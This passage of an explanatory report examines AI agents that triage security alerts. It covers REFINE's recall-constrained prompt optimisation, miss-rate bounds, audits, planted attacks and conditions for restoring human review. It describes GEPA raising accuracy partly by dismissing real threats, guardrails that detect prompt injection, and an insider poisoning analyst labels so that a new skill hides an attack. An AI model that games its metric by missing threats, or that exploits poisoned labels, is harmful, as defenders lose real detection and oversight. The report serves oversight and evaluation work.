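Other studies have found limits to these methods. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an optimised prompt raised the average score on 500 new tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 tasks used to select it. *p1* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that GEPA barely improved on the original model in mixed reasoning tasks. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that prompts optimised for one model did not reliably help other models, so a team that changes its model may have to repeat the optimisation.

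### How REFINE puts missed threats first

GEPA and ACE usually aim for the best average score, which rare threats barely affect. *REFINE*, which researchers from Baidu and East China Normal University published in September 2026, sets a different goal for a skill *S*:

maximise Accuracy(*S*), subject to Recall(*S*) = 1.0

Accuracy is the share of all alerts that receive the right verdict. Once recall is 1.0, the only mistakes left are harmless alerts that the agent escalates, so any further gain in accuracy means that the agent closes more of them.

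REFINE works on one alert type at a time and looks for the best skill as follows:

1. **First skill.** A model analyses all 100 past alerts in the sample, works out what distinguishes threats from harmless activity, and writes the first version.
2. **Sampling.** The software picks five alerts for revision. It takes missed threats first, then harmless alerts that the agent escalated, then correct verdicts.
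3. **Repeated revision.** A model rewrites the skill up to three times for these five alerts. The software accepts a rewrite only if recall does not fall and either recall or accuracy rises.
4. **Recall gate.** If no accepted rewrite catches every threat among the five, the software drops them all. Otherwise, it tests the most accurate one that does on all 100 alerts.
5. **Final choice.** When the search ends, the software selects the most accurate version that caught every threat among the 100. If there is none, analysts continue to triage these alerts themselves.

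NTLM-Hash alerts warn that a program may be stealing login secrets from a Windows computer's memory. One run on these alerts shows why the software tests each version on the whole sample, which contained eight threats and 92 harmless alerts. The first skill caught all eight threats but also escalated 44 of the harmless alerts. A revision that trusted certain familiar programs raised accuracy from 56% to 86% but missed two threats. Two further revisions were perfect on their five alerts but only 22% and 21% accurate on all 100.

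The search then went back to the first skill. After two revisions, the skill was 94% accurate and missed one threat, in which the program had a valid digital signature but lacked other identifying information. One more revision caught that threat but lowered accuracy to 91%. The software selected this version, which missed no threats.

The selected skill was a revision of one that had failed the recall requirement. REFINE keeps versions that narrowly fail as starting points for revision but never releases them. The researchers argue that subtracting points for missed threats would not work, because changing one sentence can change recall sharply. With eight threats, each one missed lowers recall by 12.5 percentage points. But a large enough penalty would rank the finished versions exactly as the final gate does, so any advantage REFINE has over a penalty must come from how it searches.

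### Results on later alerts

The researchers tested REFINE on four types of alert from a large company's SOC. For each type, REFINE revised the skill using 100 earlier alerts, and the researchers then tested the revised skill on 150 later ones. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, a freely available model, because the alerts could not leave the company. The researchers ran GEPA and ACE with the same model, alerts and limit on trial runs, but without a recall requirement. The table shows averages over three runs.

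| Alert type | Threats among the 150 | Recall without a skill | GEPA | ACE | REFINE | REFINE's accuracy, earlier → later alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 0.977 | 0.847 | 0.843 | 1.000 | 0.780 → 0.630 |
| Host-Process (suspicious programs) | 60 | 0.773 | 0.490 | 0.580 | 0.807 | 0.763 → 0.777 |
| NTLM-Hash (theft of login secrets) | 19 | 0.827 | 0.490 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 0.907 → 0.537 |
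| PROC2_HEYE (contact with an attacker's server) | 5 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 → 0.983 |

GEPA reduced recall in all four types compared with giving the agent no skill. On phishing alerts, it raised accuracy from 0.490 to 0.727, partly by dismissing real threats. A team that optimises its prompt for accuracy can therefore end up with an agent that misses more real threats.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GEPA and ACE because neither was set up to give missed threats more weight. The researchers partly addressed this by applying REFINE's final gate to ACE's prompt versions. None passed for phishing, and those that passed for Host-Process had an average recall of only 0.575 on later alerts. Filtering the finished versions was not enough, but the researchers did not run GEPA or ACE with a score that heavily penalized misses.

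REFINE did worst on Host-Process alerts, where it missed about 12 of the 60 later threats despite recall of 1.0 on the earlier alerts. It still did better than GEPA and ACE, but the agent without a skill had missed about 14, so revision caught only about two more threats.

For NTLM-Hash, the agent still caught every threat but escalated many more harmless alerts because the company's software had changed. About 88% of the harmless later alerts came from programs that did not appear in the earlier sample, such as new security products. The agent correctly dismissed 87.5% of the harmless alerts from familiar programs, but only 47.4% of those from new ones. Escalating harmless alerts is safer than missing threats, because analysts see the extra alerts. But the skill saved analysts no work. On average, the agent dismissed about 62 of the 131 harmless alerts with the skill and 66 without it, though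 the skill did help it catch about three more threats.

The savings on the other types also varied. REFINE dismissed about a third of the harmless phishing alerts, compared with a tenth for the agent without a skill. It dismissed 98% of the harmless PROC2_HEYE alerts, but the agent without a skill already dismissed 88%.

To find out which parts of REFINE mattered, the researchers removed them in turn and repeated the search on the earlier Host-Process alerts:

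| Version of REFINE | Average recall | Runs that produced a skill with recall 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.000 | 3 of 3 |
| Without the first skill | 0.933 | 0 of 3 |
| Without the priority for missed threats | 0.933 | 0 of 3 |
| Without repeated revision and the recall gate | 0.975 | 1 of 3 |
| Without any of these | 0.808 | 0 of 3 |

The parts clearly help REFINE reach its goal on the sample it learns from. But the researchers removed repeated revision and the gate together, so their separate effects are unknown. They also ran this comparison only on earlier alerts of the type in which the complete system later missed a fifth of the threats. A repeat with another model, Kimi-K2.6, reached a recall of 1.0 for all four types, but again only on the earlier alerts.

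REFINE's skills are also much shorter than ACE's playbooks, at about 4,100 to 7,600 tokens compared with 18,000 to 58,000. A shorter file makes the agent cheaper to run, because the model rereads it for every alert. An engineer can also read the whole skill before approving it and correct a sentence by hand, though the researchers did not test whether people notice bad instructions in such a file.

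### What does a run without misses prove?

Catching all of a handful of threats is weak evidence that an agent rarely misses one. Suppose the agent misses a share *q* of all threats, and the threats in a test are independent. The chance that it catches all *n* of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

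This is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. The table shows this bound for the three types in which REFINE missed nothing and for two larger tests.

| Threats tested, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 (PROC2_HEYE) | 45% |
| 19 (NTLM-Hash) | 15% |
| 66 (phishing) | 4% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger tests, the bound is close to 3 divided by *n*. The result for PROC2_HEYE is therefore compatible with an agent that misses almost half of all such threats. The three runs provide less evidence than three separate tests would, because each used the same five threats.

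In the hypothetical SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, closing dismissed alerts without review was cheaper only if the agent missed fewer than about 9.5% of threats. To show that the miss rate was that low, a team would need about 30 threats without a miss, but NTLM-Hash had only 19 threats.

The earlier alerts cannot supply the missing evidence. REFINE rejects every prompt version that misses any of them, so a released version's perfect record on those alerts does not show that it will catch new ones. *CAPO* (2026), which describes another way to optimise prompts under fixed limits, likewise notes that meeting a limit on a sample does not guarantee meeting it in general.

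Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, show how to build such a guarantee into the search. They worked on guardrails, models that decide whether to block a message to or from another AI system, but the statistics also apply to alerts. They write prompts using one set of cases, test them on another to calculate an upper bound on each prompt's miss rate, and accept only prompts whose bound is below a chosen limit. If a test has no misses, the bound is the formula above. The bound can also be calculated when there are misses. For example, 12 misses among 60 threats, roughly REFINE's Host-Process result, give a 95% upper bound of about 30%.

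The method also corrects for trying many prompts. If a team tests 20 prompts on the same threats, one may catch every threat by luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by 20. With 66 threats and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate then rises from 4% to about 9%. This correction would matter to a SOC that kept rerunning REFINE and checking each new skill against the same later alerts.

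In the guardrail experiments, every accepted prompt stayed within its limit for missed attacks on fresh test data, but the limits were generous, at 10% to 30%. With a fixed pool of 20 prompts, the method found no acceptable prompt in four of 12 settings for detecting prompt injection. A second version, which rewrites prompts using restricted feedback from the test cases, found an acceptable prompt in all 12 settings.

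The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the tested ones. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the model can invalidate it. The new programs behind REFINE's NTLM-Hash alerts show how soon such a change can happen. The guarantee also would not cover an attacker who changes tactics to avoid detection.

### Learning analysts' mistakes

In the REFINE study, a "threat" is an alert that an analyst escalated during normal work, so a recall of 1.0 means the agent escalated everything the analysts had escalated. If the whole team routinely dismisses a certain kind of break-in, the agent can dismiss it too and still have a recall of 1.0. A larger test with the same kind of labels would not reveal the problem.

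A mistaken escalation can also distort the skill. In the NTLM-Hash run, REFINE rejected the version with 94% accuracy because it missed one threat. If an analyst had escalated that alert by mistake, the search would have lost accuracy in order to reproduce the mistake.

Analysts also disagree. When they dismiss one alert and escalate another that looks the same, REFINE prompts the model to search for a difference that explains the two decisions and add it to the skill. This works if the analysts noticed a real difference, but if they had different standards, the model may produce a rule that fits both decisions by chance.

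A team can reduce its dependence on analysts' decisions by adding alerts that it knows came from attacks. Tsegai and colleagues labelled their test alerts from records of a simulated attack, so an alert counted as an attack whether or not anyone had recognised it. A SOC can do something similar with alerts from its own attack exercises, as in the backup example.

REFINE is meant to build a new skill from recent decisions when accuracy drops or when checks of closed alerts find a missed threat. Starting afresh prevents outdated rules from piling up. But if the recent decisions include alerts that the agent closed by itself, the new skill will be based partly on the agent's own mistakes. The team should therefore use only decisions made by a person.

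The method also assumes that nobody tampers with the alerts or the labels. An attacker inside the network could repeatedly trigger an alert with harmless activity until analysts get used to dismissing it. The next skill may then include a rule that hides the real attack. An engineer who reviews the new skill should look closely at any instruction that makes the agent dismiss more alerts, and check which cases it came from.

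### A similar attempt at CrowdStrike

No independent team appears to have repeated the REFINE experiment, and doing so would be difficult because the alerts are confidential. The closest comparison is *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company CrowdStrike. It used GEPA and labels from human analysts to improve a prompt for classifying alerts from Windows computers.

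Their handwritten prompt was 62.0% accurate on the validation data, the alerts set aside for choosing between versions. GEPA raised this to 87.5%, but partly by writing rigid rules, such as calling an alert benign whenever the program scored at least 70 on a measure of how common it was. The researchers considered such rules brittle and the resulting explanations useless to analysts. So they had another model grade each prompt for qualities such as flexible thresholds and using several pieces of evidence, and multiplied the prompt's accuracy by its lowest grade. The best prompt under this scoring was 72.0% accurate.

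The researchers gave up 15.5 percentage points of measured accuracy for instructions they expected to be more useful. REFINE also tells its model to state when a rule applies and to keep fixed lists of trusted programs out of the skill. But its gate checks only the verdicts, so a person still has to judge whether the instructions make sense.

On a later week of alerts, CrowdStrike's optimised prompt was 66.1% accurate. The researchers also trained the model's weights on the labelled alerts, which raised accuracy to 82.6%. This suggests that training can overcome some limits of rewriting prompts, but the training set contained 388,336 alerts, far more than most SOCs could label. Engineers also cannot read and correct weights the way they can a skill.

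Even after training, the system did worse on new alerts. CrowdStrike's analysts were comfortable with automatic closure if at least 98% of the closed alerts were harmless. The researchers set the system's confidence threshold so that 98.0% of the alerts it would have closed in the validation data were harmless. In the later week, only 90.8% of the alerts it would have closed were harmless, so the malicious share rose from 2% to about 9%.

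## When can a team remove a review step?

Analysts had labeled a later week of alerts, so CrowdStrike's researchers could see that their system did worse on that week. A team that lets a tool close alerts automatically stops getting analysts' labels for those alerts. Before removing a review step, the team therefore needs evidence that the tool rarely dismisses a threat, and a way to keep checking once nobody reads the closed alerts.

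### Extending autonomy in stages

In his August 2026 post, Brockman advises security teams to start by giving an agent read-only access and having it scan one repository or review alerts that analysts have already resolved, rather than starting with an autonomous SOC. As confidence grows, the agent can comment on pull requests, then triage live alerts, and finally close narrowly defined false positives by itself.

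| Stage | What a mistake can do | Evidence for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only scan, or review of resolved alerts | Waste somebody's time | How often the agent would have dismissed a known threat |
| Advisory comments on pull requests | Lead a developer to make a needless or harmful change | Which comments developers accept, and why they reject the others |
| Live triage, with an analyst deciding | Give an analyst a false all-clear | How the agent copes with current alerts and missing data |
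| Auto-closure of narrowly defined false positives | Remove a real attack from the queue | Only what the team's own checks find |

When a team tests an agent on resolved alerts, it can count a confirmed attack that the agent would have dismissed as the agent's mistake. But if analysts closed an alert that the agent would have escalated, either the analysts or the agent could be right, because nobody investigated further. Somebody should reopen those alerts before the team counts them as the agent's mistakes.

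How well an agent comments on code is weak evidence of how well it will triage alerts, because judging a code change and judging a login are different tasks. The team still learns from the advisory comments whether the agent's permissions work as intended and whether staff read its output, which they may not. At Elastic, which sells search and security software, early triage verdicts were right only about 60% of the time, and analysts stopped reading the summaries because checking them took longer than doing the work by hand.

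Brockman does not define how much confidence is enough to move on. When a company monitors other organisations' systems, its customers may also have a say. Ticong (2026) suggests in *OpenAI Says Cyber Defenders Need to Move at ‘Turbo Speed’* that contracts or runbooks may need to specify when a person steps in.

During its security sprint, OpenAI expanded its agents' workload separately from their permission to make changes. A team may expand an agent that can only comment from one repository to a hundred without giving it any ability to break them. A team that lets an agent close alerts can start with a single alert type. If a team expands both workload and permissions at once and the agent then misses a threat, it will be harder to tell which change to undo.

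Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude models write about 80% of the code Anthropic merges, and that an internal tool does more than half of the merging. Human engineers are still responsible for final approval, although that alone doesn't show how closely they read the code.

### The selective labels problem

When a tool closes alerts automatically, the team does not see the outcomes it would need to judge those closures. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and uses bail as its example. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered the same problem with small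 loans, where the lender knew which approved borrowers had repaid but not whether the rejected applicants would have.

In alert triage, the team lacks outcomes for closed alerts. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 alerts of one type each week, 20 of them real, and closes alerts without review. Someone then rewrites the agent's prompt to reduce false alarms. The results below are invented.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
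|---|---|---|
| Alerts escalated | 100 | 50 |
| Real threats among those escalated | 18 | 14 |
| Share of escalations that were real | 18% | 28% |
| Alerts closed without review | 900 | 950 |
| Real threats among those closed | 2 | 6 |
| Accuracy, if every closure counts as correct | 91.8% | 96.4% |

Missed threats have tripled and recall has fallen from 90% to 70%, but the team sees only a shorter queue, a larger share of real threats in it and higher accuracy. Even the true accuracy rises, from 91.6% to 95.8%, because the agent raises 46 fewer false alarms and misses only four more threats.

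Elastic's published results leave a similar gap. *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* reports that the share of correct verdicts rose from 60% to 92% after Elastic gave its agents more context, including instructions for each detection rule and analysts' reasons for closing similar cases in the previous 30 days. A verdict counts as correct if it matches the reason an analyst selected when closing the case, so the figure covers only cases that an analyst closed. A companion post, *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*, describes a workflow that closes an alert without opening a case if the first agent is highly confident that it is a false positive. No analyst selects a reason for those alerts, so the figure doesn't cover them.

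The better context probably did improve the verdicts. But analysts can now close a case with one click on a button labelled "AI Correct", so some of the agreement may come from analysts simply following the agent. The agents also treat analysts' recorded reasons as true when they look at past cases, so a careless click can influence later verdicts. Ndichu and colleagues note that research still lacks a standard, auditable way to feed outcomes back into alert filters. Without one, a filter may gradually suppress too much, or attackers may create blind spots in it.

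An analyst in a SOC can usually reopen a closed alert while the logs still exist, so the team can get the missing labels by spending analysts' time on them. Courts and lenders don't have this option, because nobody can find out later whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have returned to court, or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

The way a team chooses which closed alerts to reopen affects what it can learn from them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates under two conditions. Every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label, and among cases with the same recorded details, that chance must not depend on the outcome. Random selection from all closed alerts meets both conditions. If analysts reopen only the alerts that look odd to them, the team cannot apply their findings to the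 rest.

### How can a team find wrong closures?

In a random audit, software draws a sample of closed alerts and an analyst investigates each one again. The analyst should not see the agent's verdict until the new investigation is finished, because almost half of the analysts in Bono's phishing experiment accepted a false all-clear.

Several vendors already check samples of their tools' work. Tevet (2025) says in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* that Intezer's analysts evaluate a random 5% of the alerts its system processes. Dropzone AI uses ISO 2859-1, a standard that manufacturers use to inspect batches of goods. The standard's tables give the number of items to check in a batch and the number of defects at which the whole batch fails.

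A team can find more mistakes with the same effort by checking doubtful closures more often. The security company InfoGuard draws a random sample each week and selects critical cases much more often than minor ones, according to *AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026). Dismissals after a search that returned no records also deserve extra checks, because Tsegai and colleagues found that more than one in six were wrong.

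The team then has to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose an agent closes 10,000 alerts in a month, 1,000 of them after empty searches. Analysts audit 200 of these and 90 of the other 9,000, and find two missed threats, both after empty searches. They audited one in five of the closures after empty searches, so the team estimates about ten missed threats in total. Treating all 290 audits as one random sample would give about 69. The other 9,000 closures still need some audits, because finding no missed threats among 90 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.3%.

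Parallel decisions let a team check the agent's work while alerts are still fresh. The team holds back a random share of the alerts the agent would close and gives them to analysts who do not see its verdict. If one is a real attack, the analyst can respond at once, whereas a weekly audit might find it days later. If the agent and the analyst disagree, a second analyst investigates. This method does not catch threats that both the agent and the first analyst dismiss.

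Randomly assigning alerts can also show whether an agent helps analysts, even if nobody knows how many of the alerts were threats. D'Amour explains this result from Ben-Michael and colleagues. If a SOC randomly gives half its alerts to analysts who see the agent's verdict and half to analysts who don't, both halves should contain about the same number of threats. If the first group finds 40 and the second finds 30, the second probably missed about ten more than the first, although with such small numbers the difference could be chance. For an agent working alone, the trial can give only a range of possible results, so it is better evidence for live triage than for auto-closure.

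A team should also trace every incident back to the alerts that came before it. Only this check starts from a real attack the tool may have missed, and it can show which closure rule was at fault. But the evidence arrives late and only covers attacks that somebody noticed, so a year without a known incident may mean either that the agent made no serious mistake or that an intruder remains undetected.

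Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* suggests having AI tools grade all the work, not just a random sample, against a rubric. Grading can reveal poorly documented closures, but a well-documented closure can still be wrong. The grades are more useful for choosing which closures people should audit.

### What an audit costs

With the invented costs used in the closure rule, a SOC should close an alert without review only if the chance that it is real is below 1 in 10,000. Analysts can use the bound applied to REFINE's results to calculate how many random closures they must audit, without finding a missed threat, to be 95% confident that the chance is below this threshold.

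The table assumes ten minutes per audit, because the analyst has to repeat the investigation and not merely read a summary.

| Limit on threats among closures | Audits needed, with no miss | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 5,000 |

Five thousand hours is 625 eight-hour shifts, or nearly a year's work for three analysts. If the audits find one missed threat, the sample must grow to about 47,400 closures to support the same limit. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every threat. If they recognise only 80%, the team needs about 37,500 audits that find no missed threats. The limit applies to each alert type separately, so a team that wants to automate ten types would have to repeat the audits for each one.

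Ordinary quality control falls far short of these numbers. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how Expel, which monitors customers' systems, checked its human analysts' work before the current agents existed. Expel sampled 20 of about 500 alerts a day, with a limit of four defects. At that rate, 30,000 audits would take more than four years. The defects included lapses in procedure, so Expel was not accepting four missed attacks. Even a day with no missed attacks in the sample would only show that the miss rate was below about 14%.

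A 5% sample like Intezer's would be faster in the hypothetical SOC, where the agent closes about 9,491 alerts a day. Analysts would audit about 475 alerts a day and reach 30,000 audits in nine weeks, but this would take about ten analysts every day.

Smaller audits are still worthwhile because they can catch a serious decline quickly. In the example with the rewritten prompt, six of the 950 closures in a week were real threats. An audit of about 475 closures over several such weeks would take about 80 hours and have a 95% chance of including at least one real threat. A team can also audit fewer closures when a mistake does less harm. If missing a certain type of alert costs $5,000 instead of $100,000, the limit is 1 in 500, and auditing 1,500 closures is enough.

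Closures that follow an explicit rule are the easiest to audit. Before any agent sees an alert, Elastic runs fixed database queries for known harmless patterns. One query checks whether the address behind the alert also had a low-risk login in the past 24 hours. If so, the workflow closes the alert and tags it with the reason. An engineer can look for weaknesses in the rule instead of waiting for a sample to reveal them. This query does not check that the login belonged to the same user, so an employee's normal login might cause the workflow to close an alert about an intruder on that employee's laptop. Elastic's engineers limit the risk by choosing which detection rules may use each check.

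### What planted attacks add

A team needs far fewer planted attacks than audits to test the agent, because every planted attack is a known threat and nearly all audited alerts are harmless. In the hypothetical SOC, where one alert in 1,000 is real, about 30 planted attacks without a miss would support the same decision as 30,000 audits.

The saving depends on the planted attacks being as hard to recognise as real ones, and on the team knowing how common real attacks are. The team can estimate how common they are only from the attacks it has found, so if many have gone unnoticed, the true share of threats among closures is higher than the team calculated.

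A large set of planted alerts can still contain few examples of some attack techniques. Of the 225 attack alerts in the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 126 came from an attacker searching a web server for hidden directories and 94 from scans of the publishing software WordPress. Only two concerned an attacker gaining administrator rights. If an agent caught both, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate for such alerts would still be 78%. The team should count results separately for each technique and plant more of the rare, dangerous ones.

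Testers should carry out the attack in a controlled way, so that it leaves the usual traces in the logs. If they only copy an old alert into the queue, an agent that searches for related activity will find none and may dismiss the alert for that reason. They should also avoid accounts and addresses that the agent can identify as belonging to an exercise. Even a realistic exercise covers only techniques the testers know, so it cannot show how the agent will handle a new one. The team therefore also needs random audits, which can include attacks that nobody thought of.

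### When should review come back?

Before a team switches on auto-closure, it should write down its conditions for restoring review, while nobody yet has a reason to defend the automation.

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent closes a real threat | Review all alerts of that type, and reopen earlier closures with the same reason |
| Agreement with independent analysts falls | Investigate the disagreements, and pause auto-closure if the agent is at fault |
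| The supplier or the team changes the model | Start again with resolved alerts, then run the new model in shadow mode |
| Somebody changes the prompt, a skill or the agent's memory | Repeat the tests on past attacks before release |
| The environment changes, for example through new software or a lost log source | Review alerts from the affected systems until the agent has passed new tests |

A missed threat counts even if it caused no damage, because the same reasoning may have closed other alerts. A fall in agreement often gives an earlier warning, since disagreements are much more common than missed attacks. Suppose the agent and independent analysts normally agree on 97% of alerts. In 200 parallel decisions, the team would expect about six disagreements, and 13 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The team could therefore pause auto-closure at 13. The analysts still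 need to decide without seeing the agent's verdict, because otherwise they may follow it and agreement may stay high.

A new model needs the most caution, since recall varied widely between models in Tsegai and colleagues' test. A supplier may replace the model behind a hosted product, so the contract should require notice. Changes in the environment are harder to spot because they happen without anyone changing the agent. If the team responds by building a new skill, as REFINE's developers propose, it should stop automatic closure until it has tested that skill.

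Wirespeed, which automates alert handling for its customers, has published an unusually clear threshold. Its co-founder Reynolds, in *AQL*, explains that the company randomly samples cases at regular intervals and sorts defects into three classes:

- Failing to escalate an alert is critical, and the limit is 0%.
- Putting an alert in the wrong category is major, and the limit is 2.5%.
- Unclear or incomplete information for the customer is minor, and the limit is 4%.

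Wirespeed fails a whole batch if the sample contains even one missed escalation. People then review every case from that period, and Wirespeed immediately emails the affected customer's users. But the sample may not contain the miss. If a batch has one missed threat and the sample covers 5% of the cases, the batch will pass 95% of the time. A team that copies the rule should also decide whether the tool may keep closing alerts while people review a failed batch.

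Bortoluzzi writes that at InfoGuard, frequent rejected batches lead to larger samples and stricter limits, while lasting good quality leads to fewer checks and eventually lets some batches pass without detailed inspection. This uses analysts' time sensibly for common mistakes, but it is riskier for missed attacks because a long run of small, clean samples can hide a rare failure. The team should keep a minimum number of random audits however good the results look. InfoGuard does not publish its limits or how often batches fail.

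Few companies appear to have published an account of turning auto-closure back off, and vendors have little commercial reason to publish one. OpenAI's pause in routing code findings is a partial example. The company moved from a small reviewed batch to repeated runs, but did not publish the error rates at which it stopped and resumed.

Restoring review also requires people who can do it. At five minutes per alert, reading every alert the agent closes in the hypothetical SOC would take about 99 analyst shifts a day. A team that has reassigned most of its analysts cannot staff that immediately. It should decide in advance which alert types people will review first, and keep enough analysts practiced at reviewing them.
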